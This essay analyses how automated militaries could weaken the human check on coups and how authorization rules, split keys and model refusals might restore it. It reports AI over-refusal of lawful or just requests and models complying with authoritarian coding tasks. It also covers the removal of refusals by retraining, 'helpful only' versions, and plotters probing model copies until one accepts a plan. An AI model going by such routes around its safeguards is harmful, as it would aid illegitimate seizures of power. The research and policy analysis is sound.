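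Soldiers who accept a duty to refuse unlawful orders still have to decide which orders are unlawful. War on the Rocks points out that American officers swear to defend the Constitution, and that Lieutenant William Calley could not excuse his part in the 1968 My Lai massacre by saying he had followed orders. A former army lawyer recalls in Deccan Herald's *Trump has put the military in an impossible situation* that he told thousands of soldiers they had an obligation to refuse orders that broke clear requirements of the law. Few orders are as clearly unlawful as those at My Lai, and Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law*, argues that without clear definitions commanders risk issuing unlawful orders and troops risk obeying them.

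In September 2025 American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the government said was carrying drugs, then struck again and killed the survivors. Orpett, the executive editor of the legal site Lawfare, asked two former military lawyers why the forces had followed an order that legal analysts call clearly unlawful. The government maintains that the second strike was legal, so an officer who wanted to refuse would have had to trust his own reading of the law over his superiors'.

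That November six members of Congress, all veterans of the military or the intelligence services, released a video telling troops that they could refuse illegal orders. *Just follow orders or obey the law*, in the Kiowa County Press, reports that one of the six, Senator Elissa Slotkin, said serving troops had told her they were worried about their own liability. President Trump called the video seditious. Soldiers who had heard the same rule in routine briefings now had reason to wonder whether their colleagues saw the rule as law or as a party position. That doubt matters because an officer who expects to refuse alone is less likely to refuse.

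### What people do under orders

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested how far ordinary people would obey. He told volunteers at Yale that they were helping with a study of memory. An experimenter then told each volunteer to give a man in another room increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor.

Milgram also described the experiment to 110 other people and asked how they would behave. All said they would stop at some point. In the best-known version, 26 of the 40 participants continued to the end.

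This gap is a reason to discount what soldiers say in surveys. If 80 per cent of operators really would refuse to help seize power, and a plan needed five of them, all five would almost never comply. If only a third of that 80 per cent actually refused, all five would comply about one time in five.

Milgram ran many versions, and the differences among them are more useful here than the headline figure.

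| Version | Participants | Share who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter is in the room | 40 | 65% |
| The experimenter gives orders by telephone | 40 | About 20% |
| Two fellow teachers, who are actors, refuse | 40 | 10% |
| Someone else presses the switch while the participant does other tasks | 40 | 93% |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 20 | 0% |

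In Milgram's experiments, seeing two peers refuse cut obedience from 65 per cent to 10. Jerry Burger tested the effect of a single refusal in a partial replication published in 2009. For ethical reasons he stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the man in the other room demands to be let out. In the basic version, 28 of 40 participants (70 per cent) were ready to go on. Among those who had first watched another teacher refuse, 19 of 30 (63 per cent) still were, and chance could easily explain the difference. Burger's refuser left before the man had demanded to stop, so his example may have had less influence than those of Milgram's two.

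Obedience had not faded in Poland either. In a version that Dariusz Doliński and colleagues published in 2017, 72 of 80 participants pressed all ten buttons they were asked to press.

A lone refuser may persuade nobody, and a refuser in a small group is more likely to be alone. In a battalion of 500, a hesitant soldier may see several others holding back. In a team of five operators, each has only four colleagues to watch, and they may work in different buildings.

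The result with two experimenters is more encouraging, because nearly all the participants stopped as soon as the experimenters began to disagree. If people in uniform behave similarly, a court or legislature that publicly contradicts a president could make refusal much easier, as long as the operators hear of it.

Nearly everyone who did only a supporting task continued to the end. This gives some evidence for Roger Berkowitz's suspicion that programmers and electricians would find their work for a tyrant easier to justify than soldiers would. VanderMolen is a real example. According to the air force's summary of his hearing, he could not take part in launching a nuclear weapon but felt no responsibility for any combat use of the intelligence he had processed. (He disputed the summary's description of his objection to nuclear weapons.)

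Unlike soldiers, Milgram's volunteers had no legal duty to refuse and no colleagues to answer to afterwards. Some also suspected a trick. In 2020, Gina Perry and colleagues reported, based on Milgram's unpublished records, that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. This suggests people are less willing to cause harm than the headline figure implies, but an operator whose commander has told him that the legislators inside a building are terrorists may also doubt that he is doing wrong.

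### Soldiers, operators and engineers

Automation moves some decisive roles to people outside the armed forces, whose duties and habits are different.

| | Soldiers in a unit | Weapon operators | Company engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful order | Yes | Yes | No military duty, though knowingly helping with a crime is itself usually a crime |
| Oath | In the United States, to the Constitution | The same | None, but usually a promise of confidentiality |
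| Training | Basic law of war | The same, with more practice in acting quickly | Mostly technical |
| Knowledge of the use | What they see in front of them | What their screens show | Often little, since they work months in advance |
| Usual penalty for refusing | Court martial if the order was lawful | The same, and loss of the post | Loss of the job |
| Time to replace them | Hours for a whole unit | Minutes if others have the training | Weeks or months, unless another company has a substitute |

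Engineers are well placed to act as a check because they can refuse without risking prison and often have skills that are hard to replace. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees, roughly 5 per cent of the staff, signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone video, and about a dozen resigned. Google promised not to develop AI for weapons and let the contract lapse the next year.

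The Pentagon gave the work to other companies, including Palantir, and Project Maven became one of its main AI systems. Google dropped its promise in February 2025. The protest changed one company's conduct for about seven years and hardly delayed the programme.

Companies have since been quicker to dismiss protesters. In August 2025 Microsoft fired at least four employees after protests against its work for the Israeli military, including a sit-in at its president's office. The following month it cut off some services to an Israeli unit, but it was also facing press reports, so it is hard to say how much the employees achieved. In February 2026 several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the limits that Anthropic had set on military use of its models. OpenAI still signed a contract with the Pentagon, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work,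 resigned over it.

None of these protests concerned a seizure of power. Engineers who disagree about drone video might agree in opposing the closure of a parliament, but they would have to know about it. The Google employees could organise because colleagues had talked about Maven inside the company and then journalists reported it. Engineers on a classified project may not know who else is working on it, and they break the law if they tell the public. An engineer asked to make a fleet of robots give priority to commands sent with the president's credentials may think this is just a sensible rule for emergencies.

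### What a small group makes easier

Relying on a few people does have advantages. A state cannot assess the character of every recruit, but it can spend months on each of five operators. It can rehearse both lawful and unlawful orders with them and give them a lawyer they can call at any hour. It can also guarantee their salaries and pensions if they refuse an order in good faith.

Each of five operators whose consent the plan needs would also know that his decision mattered. A missile officer, by contrast, can tell himself that other crews will fire whatever he does. Slate makes this point about a crew with doubts, whose refusal would save a few million people out of tens of millions.

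People close to the top can also use their position to gain power. Slate repeats a report that James Schlesinger, Nixon's defence secretary, told commanders near the end of Nixon's presidency to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the president. If he did, he may have protected the country from an erratic leader, but he also gave himself a power over an elected president's orders that nobody had voted to give him. A less scrupulous official could use the same power to seize control.

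Vetting benefits whoever controls it. Suppose half of all candidates for operator posts would refuse to help with a seizure. Without vetting, five operators chosen at random would all comply about 3 per cent of the time. Now suppose a test of character passes 90 per cent of the candidates who would refuse and 30 per cent of those who would comply. Three quarters of those who pass would refuse, so five operators chosen from them would all comply only about once in 1,000 times. A president who wanted obedient operators could instead appoint people who failed the test. Only one in eight of them would refuse, so all five would comply 51 per cent of the time.

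A leader can do this kind of selection lawfully and in the open. In February 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the army and the air force, and said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. Governments are entitled to choose their senior officers, and a new minister may have good reasons to replace them. In a whole officer corps, such changes take many years to affect the people who would have to carry out an illegal order. If five operators controlled the force, a minister could replace all of them in a week.

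Bribes and threats also work better on a small group. A plotter with $50 million could offer 500 soldiers $100,000 each, or five operators $10 million each. He could watch the families of five operators, but not those of 500 soldiers. A small group is easier to protect too, since bodyguards for five people cost little, but in a self-coup the president may command them.

A small group that handles the work of many also tends to work too fast. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* cited intelligence officers who said they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target recommended by an AI system before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied that it relied on the system in this way. Petrov had minutes, and he could compare the computer's conclusion with satellite images. An operator cannot make such a comparison if all their information comes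 from the system that proposes the action.

### Ideal soldiers

Arguments for keeping people in charge of weapons can overestimate people's judgement and self-control. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller argues that critics of these weapons compare machines with a soldier who perceives the world accurately, reasons well, controls his anger and reliably acts on his judgement. Decades of psychological research, he writes, show that no such soldier exists. He expects that machines will eventually comply with the law of war better than people do. He also rejects the idea that a weapon "decides" to kill, because the people who determined what it would attack have already made that decision.

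Heller writes about battlefields, where the main question is whether a weapon hits lawful targets. Someone seizing power may want a weapon that hits exactly what he chooses, so greater accuracy would not protect anyone from him. But Heller's warning against idealising soldiers also applies to refusals. The troops at My Lai and most of those who entered Beijing in 1989 could have refused and did not.

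The many-hands argument can hold even if each person seldom refuses, because a large group may still stop a plan. Five people can't rely on numbers in this way. They have to notice that the order is unlawful, trust their own judgement over a superior's and act within minutes, which is close to requiring a kind of soldier that, according to Heller, does not exist.

### When a few people could be enough

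A few people's norms could stop a seizure if the plan needed nearly all of them and the plotters could not replace them in time. Even an operator with strong convictions is in a weaker position than Xu Qinxian was in Beijing if a colleague can take over his post in ten minutes.

These few people would also need to learn the purpose of an order from a source that the person giving it does not control. An operator in Orvania who receives a set of coordinates cannot judge the order unless he can see that they mark the parliament and can hear from someone inside it.

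These few people would need protection that takes effect as soon as they refuse. The court that vindicated VanderMolen took six years, and by then he could no longer have influenced any launch. If refusers keep their posts until an independent body has heard them, they can go on refusing instead of only appealing their removal.

Who appoints the operators matters at least as much as how carefully they are vetted. If the president chose all five, he would vet them for loyalty to himself. If the legislature, the courts and the armed forces each had a say, he would have to find candidates who could satisfy all of them and still obey him. That is possible, particularly if one party controls all three, but it would take longer and more people would notice.

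Missile crews meet few of these conditions. They have minutes to act, do not know their targets and are screened for readiness to fire. This is largely because a country may need to answer a nuclear attack before it destroys the missiles. A government seldom has a lawful reason to send armed machines against its own citizens within minutes, so the operators of machines used at home could have hours to ask what an order is for, with little loss to the country's defence against foreign enemies.

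## Can authorization rules, or refusals built into machines, restore the check?

Nuclear states have always relied on more than the consciences of missile crews. They also use locks and procedures designed for situations where a few people control enormous force, and an automated army would need similar safeguards. Another option is to build machines that refuse a plotter's orders, even after he has replaced his soldiers with them.

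### Coded locks and pairs of officers

In the 1950s some American generals could have used the nuclear weapons in their charge without the president's permission. General Horace Wade, who served under Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, recalled that Power could have launched the command's force and knew it.

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks, called permissive action links, keep a warhead from detonating until someone enters the right code, which comes from the top of the chain of command. According to PolicyRisk, an online reference work, the codes change regularly. A rogue general or a thief could therefore hold a weapon without being able to use it.

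The two-person rule guards against misuse by people who have lawful access to the weapons. In a Minuteman control centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew in another centre has to do the same. If one officer in 1,000 were willing to launch without orders, both officers would be willing in about one pair in a million, as long as neither could talk the other into it.

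Both safeguards stop people below the president from launching without him. They do nothing to stop the president, because the codes exist to prove that an order comes from him. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, describes the authority as his alone. He may ask senior officers for advice, but they must then pass on his decision and carry it out. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, notes that, as an exception, officers may object that an order violates the law of armed conflict. Kurtz (2024), in *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization?*, argued that critics of this system need not worry because the country can count on the integrity of its military. The removal of Major Hering, who had only asked how he would recognise an unlawful order, is a reason to doubt this.

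The US nuclear launch procedure concentrates authority on purpose. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* counts it as a virtue that the procedure takes the decision away from the military and gives it to the presidency. Wellerstein (2020), a historian of nuclear weapons, concluded that practically every nuclear-armed state appears to leave the decision to one leader. Pakistan is a partial exception among the states compared in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Finger on the Button* (2019), since it formally gives the decision to a committee under the prime minister.

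Several proposals would add a check on the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How to Limit the President's Single-handed Authority* (2020) recommends requiring at least one other official to agree before the military carries out an order to use nuclear weapons. In 2018 the political scientist Richard Betts and the lawyer Matthew Waxman suggested that, before a first strike, the defence secretary should certify that the order is genuine and the attorney general should certify that it is lawful. But the president appoints both and can dismiss them, so they would be a weaker check than officials he cannot remove.

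Whether Congress could impose such a rule depends partly on where the president's authority comes from. The Congressional Research Service regards that authority as inherent in his constitutional role as commander-in-chief. Brookings (2020) points out that it also rests on statutes, which Congress can amend.

### Safeguards for an automated brigade

Torges, who warned that automation could leave an army with a single point of failure, sorts the nuclear safeguards into integrity of command, containment and soundness of command. Suppose Orvania has an automated brigade of 1,200 armed machines in four battalions.

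Integrity of command means the force acts only on genuine orders. Each machine in the brigade would check an order's digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, before acting on it. This would stop a hacker who broke into the radio network, or eight dismissed soldiers who got into the vehicle park at night. Orders would also expire, so nobody could record a genuine one and send it again a month later.

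Torges expects commanders to want this safeguard because it protects their control. That is true of whoever holds the highest key, but officers lower down may see it as an insult. In the 1960s the Royal Navy objected to coded locks, arguing that it would be "invidious" to suggest that senior officers might defy their orders. British missile submarines reportedly still lack such locks.

Containment limits the damage if someone steals a key or corrupts a machine. The brigade commander's key would work only for his own 1,200 machines. Each battalion would have a separate network, and software updates would reach one battalion at a time, so a stolen battalion key or a bad update would affect at most a quarter of the brigade. Commanders have reason to want this too, although separate networks make it harder for battalions to work together. They have much less reason to want a limit on how many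 machines they can command themselves. If the president's key works for every machine in the country, containment at lower levels protects his control without restricting him.

Soundness of command concerns whether the force should obey a genuine order. It can mean requiring more than one party to approve the use of force, or allowing refusals lower down on narrow grounds such as legality. The brigade might need a signature from outside the army before any machine entered the capital, or its machines might refuse to attack the legislature whoever gave the order. Of Torges's safeguards, only this one can stop a president who attempts a self-coup. Torges says commanders often resist it because it constrains them, and their agreement is typically needed to introduce it.

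Leaders may have less choice about accepting an authorization rule if the legislature pays for the machines, because it can make the money conditional on requiring a second signature. This will be easier before the machines enter service, when a government that expects to be in opposition in four years has some reason to limit its successor. A president who already commands an obedient force has a strong reason to keep it.

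### Several offices, and no one with enough

Suppose Orvania's automated force has 3,000 machines in 20 groups of 150. Each group has one operator, whose key works only for that group, and nobody may hold two keys. If 30 per cent of the force is enough to seize power, a plotter needs six groups. The president may send the force to the border on his own authority. To use any of it inside the country, he also needs signatures from two of three other officials: the speaker of parliament, a judge the supreme court picks, and the chief of staff.

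If each of the three would sign an illegal order with probability *x*, independently of the others, the chance that at least two would sign is

3x² − 2x³

With *x* at 10 per cent, this comes to 2.8 per cent. If *x* is instead the chance that an official fails to answer in time, the same formula gives the chance that a lawful order stalls, because two silent officials out of three are enough to hold it up. Requiring a different number of signatures makes one of these errors rarer and the other more common.

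| Signatures needed besides the president's | Chance that an illegal order passes | Chance that a lawful order stalls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |

The president would also need six of the 20 operators to agree. If nine in ten would refuse, the chance that at least six would agree is about 1 per cent, and the chance that both checks fail is about one in 3,000. But he could look for willing operators in advance, so most of the protection comes from the offices.

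The offices protect the country only if they are independent of the president. Suppose there is a one in five chance that his party controls two of them and both would sign anything. An illegal order would then pass about 22 per cent of the time instead of 2.8 per cent. So a rule like this works best when different parties or procedures fill the offices. It is weakest after one party has won everything, when a self-coup may be most tempting.

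Cryptography can enforce such a rule without relying on a clerk to check signatures. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a method of dividing a secret key among several people so that a chosen number of them can use it but any fewer cannot. In the simplest case, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each office receives one other point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. Orvania's machines could require a key that two offices must produce together, as well as the president's signature.

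This protects the key, but an engineer could bypass all three offices by installing software that works without it. A change to the software should therefore need the same signatures as an order to use the machines at home.

Officials can also approve requests out of habit. Military Times' *The military’s fabled ‘human in the loop’ for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) recalls the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982 that often halted with unclear error messages. Operators got used to pressing a key to proceed, sometimes dozens or hundreds of times a day, and one patient received repeated overdoses because the operator kept restarting the machine. The Therac-25 had six overdose accidents, three of them fatal. A speaker of parliament who had to approve every patrol would soon stop reading the requests, but she would read them carefully if she got only two or three a year.

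### Several suppliers and smaller commands

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no one person command enough of it to carry out a coup. The number of suppliers needed, and the share one person can safely command, depend on how much of the force a coup would require. If a coup needs 30 per cent and three suppliers each provide a third of the machines, a secret loyalty in one company's software would be enough. With four equal suppliers, each provides 25 per cent, so the software of two would have to contain one.

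That arithmetic overstates the protection if the suppliers are not independent. Several contractors may build on one developer's AI model, and even different models make similar mistakes. A single planning system that gives orders to every supplier's machines would also undo the separation. Using four suppliers also costs more, since the army needs four sets of spare parts and four kinds of training. A small country might not find four companies willing to sell.

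Limiting how many drones one person can command costs less, but commanders have military reasons to object. An air defence commander may need most of a country's drones at once to stop a large attack. Orvania could give him that authority at the border for 24 hours, then return each group of drones to its own operator unless parliament voted for an extension.

### Speed and paralysis

War may leave no time for several people to approve an order. Lacey (2026) argued in *Humanity's Last Order* that advanced AI could make warfare faster than human thought. If so, even one person's approval may take too long in some battles, and a side that required three would lose them. But the time available varies, even for nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that leaders may have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles,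 but days or weeks in other crises.

Orvania's rule avoids most of the problem by exempting the border, so defense against a foreign army would not have to wait for the speaker of parliament's approval. The rule could still delay lawful uses at home, such as stopping a terrorist attack, but police with ordinary weapons could act while the offices considered the request.

A plotter could also exploit the exemption. A president could claim that a foreign attack was under way, much as President Yoon tried to create a pretext for martial law by sending drones over Pyongyang. To reduce this risk, Orvania could let machines at the border fire without the extra signatures but still require the signatures for any move towards the capital. If an enemy reached the capital, that rule would delay the response when the country most needed speed.

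An enemy could also try to kill the officials or cut their communications. Deputies would help. If each deputy was also available 90 per cent of the time, the chance that an office could not answer would fall from 10 to 1 per cent, and the chance that a lawful order would stall from 2.8 to 0.03 per cent. But each deputy is another person who might sign an illegal order. If either the official or the deputy could sign, the chance that an illegal order would pass would rise from 2.8 to about 9.5 per cent. Letting a deputy sign only when the official could not answer would avoid most of this increase, provided that the plotter could not make the official unavailable.

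Consent rules can also help a coup by preventing a government from defending itself. When Ehrhardt's brigade marched on Berlin in 1920, all but two of the senior commanders refused to protect the government quarter. A rule that gave the army a veto over the use of force at home would have made their refusal legally binding. In Orvania, the speaker and the judge could approve the defence of the parliament even if the chief of staff refused. This is a good reason to require two signatures out of three instead of all three.

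### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In the 1983 film *WarGames*, the American military replaces missile officers with a computer because some officers failed to turn their keys in a simulated strike. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* cites the film as a warning about removing people to gain efficiency. An army that removed them could still use machines that refuse some orders, and AI companies already train their models to refuse many requests.

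Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, applies the many-hands argument to AI. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. The model would be acting as a soldier might who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. The company mostly prefers to cultivate judgement in its models, but one of its few absolute prohibitions is on helping with extreme and illegitimate seizures of control.

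OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranks the company's own rules above instructions from businesses that use its models, and those above instructions from individual users. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI promised not to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes. It also told the models not to enforce law or morality on their own initiative, for example by reporting wrongdoing to outsiders.

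Anthropic addresses seizures of power more directly than OpenAI, but both companies want their models to refuse without actively resisting. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people with a legitimate role in overseeing it, including when they tell it to stop. A robot that followed this approach would refuse to close Orvania's parliament, but it would not defend the parliament, and it would let an authorised person switch it off. Most soldiers at Burma Camp also declined to join at first, but the eight plotters carried on. A refusal by machines would matter more in a highly automated army, because the plotters would need the machines to do most of the work.

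Machines that fought plotters on their own initiative would be far more dangerous than machines that only refused orders. If their software mistook a lawful change of government for a coup, they would use force to stop it, which would itself be a coup. A machine that wrongly refuses an order does less damage because it stays inactive.

Neither document covers weapons in much detail. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its "mainline, general-access" models and acknowledges that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. A model inside an army's command system would probably be one of these. Anthropic has committed to keep working out how such models can meet the constitution's main objectives, but the published text does not specify which of its refusals these models would keep.

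### Machines that follow the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues proposed a more general rule, that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them to break it. They warned about "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for the people they served, and were especially concerned that governments could use them in place of officials who might refuse. They thought the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights.

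Human Rights Watch warned in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that dictators could use robots against their own people without fearing that troops would turn on them. A robot that refused unlawful orders would answer part of this objection. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had already proposed an "ethical governor" that would stop a weapon from making attacks that break the law of war. His design let an operator override the governor and take responsibility for doing so. The override would be useful if the software made a mistake in battle, but because of it the governor would give little protection against an operator who supported a coup.

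A soldier's legal duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful order is hard to transfer to a robot, because courts can punish soldiers but not robots. The duty would have to fall on the people who design and deploy the robot. Supporters of built-in refusal can argue that an army must already use weapons capable of complying with the law of war, and that refusal is another way to comply. Opponents can argue that commanders are responsible for their weapons only if they control them. It is unclear who would answer for soldiers' deaths if a robot wrongly refused to fire.

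Heller argues that a weapon never decides to kill, because people made that decision beforehand. If that is right, a weapon's refusal is also a decision its designers made, months earlier and without knowing the circumstances. Whether this is acceptable depends on who the designers were and how narrow a rule they wrote.

Armies and their suppliers often treat a model's refusal as a fault. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of test questions based on military doctrine, counts any refusal to answer as a failure to tell lawful military conduct from prohibited violence. That is reasonable for its questions, which all had valid answers. Refusing to discuss the law of neutrality, for example, would hinder a military lawyer without helping to protect a parliament from a seizure of power.

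### Do models refuse to help seize power?

For *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andrew Hall tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios based on historical authoritarian methods. The scenarios included requests for help with mass surveillance, disinformation and the persecution of critics. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent.

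Almost all of this resistance disappeared when Hall asked the models to make routine changes to software that plainly served an authoritarian purpose. For example, GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without raising concerns about its purpose. Opus 4.6 gave a rare refusal when the code would have identified political dissidents. Other language models scored the responses, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of the scores against human judgements.

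*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals more broadly, with 768 requests to 24 models. The models refused 3.1 per cent of requests in which the user gained power without taking it from anyone, 14.5 per cent of requests to take power away from someone else, and 23.6 per cent of power grabs, in which the user gained what another party lost. They refused 13.8 per cent of power grabs at the expense of one person and 41.3 per cent of those at the expense of a whole society.

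These rates should not be taken as the chance that a model would refuse to help with a coup. Martorell and colleagues deliberately left out how the user intended to gain power, so many requests could have had lawful answers, and they switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. The rise from 13.8 to 41.3 per cent is more informative than either figure, because it suggests that the models respond to how many people stand to lose. The models also refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent. That might make refusal more likely where software passes orders to other software, but the sender's claim to be an AI agent could be false.

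Models do better when a request plainly breaks the law of war. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test in which eight models received 322 such requests, including requests for advice on targeting civilians. Most refused over 90 per cent, and the best refused more than 98 per cent. The paper still calls this ability fragile, because the requests were obviously illegal and the models might not do as well under sustained pressure or with more autonomy.

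None of these tests gave a model control of weapons. They show that developers can train models to refuse openly illegitimate requests, and that some have done so much more thoroughly than others. They provide little evidence of how a robot would respond to a set of coordinates and an instruction to let nobody through.

### Orders that hide their purpose

Hall's software requests resemble the orders a machine would receive in a real seizure. Plotters seldom announce what they are doing, as Lieutenant Essone's men learned in Gabon. An automated command system would also break the plan into small tasks that don't look illegal on their own. The machines may get all their information from the person giving the orders.

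Models trained to be more suspicious would refuse many lawful orders for every illegal one they caught, because illegal orders are so rare. Suppose Orvania's machines receive 100,000 orders a year, and one in a million is part of a seizure of power. If the software catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly refuses one lawful order in 1,000, it will refuse about 100 lawful orders a year and catch about one illegal order a decade. Commanders would learn to override refusals, as Therac-25 operators learned to press a key to continue past error messages.

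A narrower rule works much better. If the software checked only orders to use force inside the country, and there were 50 of those a year, it would wrongly refuse one about every 20 years. An even simpler option would combine the two safeguards by building the authorization rule into the machines, which would refuse to use force at the parliament, the courts or the broadcaster unless two of the three offices had signed. A cover story would not defeat this rule, because the machine would not have to work out the order's purpose.

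### When the law is unclear

People who attempt self-coups usually claim legal authority. Yoon declared martial law under a power South Korea's constitution gives to presidents. A machine that refused only manifestly unlawful orders might have helped him until he ordered it to remove lawmakers, and perhaps even then if he told it they were obstructing a lawful decree.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that refusing explicit violations in war may not be enough, because real conflicts also contain complex grey zones. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of models on 136 military scenarios, found that how often a model refused had little to do with how well it followed the law of war when it did answer. No model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet region, although the violence was comparable to that in other regions. Refusals that depend on the region named are weak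 evidence that a model understands the law in general.

Refusals built into machines can also help the people seizing power. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. On the night of Yoon's declaration, lawmakers climbed the Assembly's fence to get past the police, who had closed the entrances. A model with this tendency might have refused to help them.

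Someone must settle unclear cases, and rules built into the machines could only set what they do in the meantime. The machines could hold their positions until a court ruled, which would favour whoever had already moved them into place, or return to their bases, which would leave the decision to whoever still had soldiers. If they have been sent against a legislature, returning to base seems the better default, because a legislature that can meet can usually settle the matter by a vote.

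### Owners who remove the refusals

Whoever can change a machine's software controls what it refuses to do, whereas soldiers can refuse according to their own conscience. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that supplies military AI, argued that military models should never refuse legitimate questions. They removed most refusals from one of their own models with little loss of ability. They wanted the model to answer soldiers' questions, but the result suggests that an owner with full access to a model can retrain it to refuse less.

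Developers keep versions of their models that do not refuse requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions a "helpful only" version that exists during training and has no safeguards. Anthropic's report on Opus 5 describes testing such a version on influence campaigns alongside the finished model, which continued to refuse. Companies need these versions to measure what a model could do without its safeguards, but anyone who obtained one would have the model's abilities without its refusals.

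Hall accepts this limit. In a later post on his newsletter, Free Systems, he wrote that the head of an AI company or a powerful official can always get around a model's restrictions, and that restraining such people requires rules outside the model. An army could require several independent offices to approve each change to a weapon's software, and each weapon could check for their signatures before accepting the change. This would make it harder to retrain the weapons secretly. The decision would again rest with a small group of people, but they would at least be considering the change months before anyone needed it for a coup.

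### The same answer from every copy

Copies of one model make the same mistakes. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) warn in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that relying on shared models also reduces the diversity that lets people recognise what the models miss.

A plotter can test a model without much risk. A soldier asked to help close the parliament may report him, but a copy of the army's model running on a computer he controls will not. Suppose the model has an independent 5 per cent chance of accepting each description of the plan. After trying 60 descriptions, he has about a 95 per cent chance of having found at least one that it accepts, and every machine in the force would probably accept it too. Strict limits on who can hold copies, and logs of every test sent to an outside office, would restore some of the risk that plotters used to face when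 sounding out soldiers.

Whether a model refuses can depend on how someone describes the plan, and using several different models would only partly solve this. A fixed rule about signatures gives the same answer regardless of the description.

### Who writes the refusals

The people who write the rules for what a machine refuses hold a decisive role. Hall quotes Defence Secretary Hegseth accusing Anthropic of wanting to "seize veto power" over military operations. But a government that controls the rules can write them to protect itself.

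A model that refuses to help citizens organise would obstruct the crowds and strikes that have stopped coups, and there is some evidence of such refusals in models already in use. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in the country. Models from Chinese developers were much more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. They were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. The study could not show whether Chinese regulation caused this, because the models also differ in their training data and design.

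The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found a similar pattern outside China in *An Export We Don't Want*. Models refused 34 per cent of requests for politically critical material about countries that punish criticism, and 14 per cent of such requests about countries that do not. Some of those refusals may come from caution about users' safety rather than government pressure, but the users get no help either way.

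According to Free Systems, Anthropic now uses Hall's scenarios to train and evaluate its models, under the name "Undermining liberal democracy", and Opus 4.8 did better on them than its predecessors. Because training on the scenarios makes a good score less informative, Hall wants new ones that developers have not seen. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a critique of the company's wider testing, adds that models may recognise when they are being tested, and that most of the graders came from the same model family.

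A legislature could itself decide which orders military machines must refuse, publish those rules, and pay an independent body to test the machines with scenarios that neither the army nor the supplier has seen. A ruling party could still write the rules in its own favour, but it would have to do so publicly and before the machines were in place, when opponents, courts and voters could still object.
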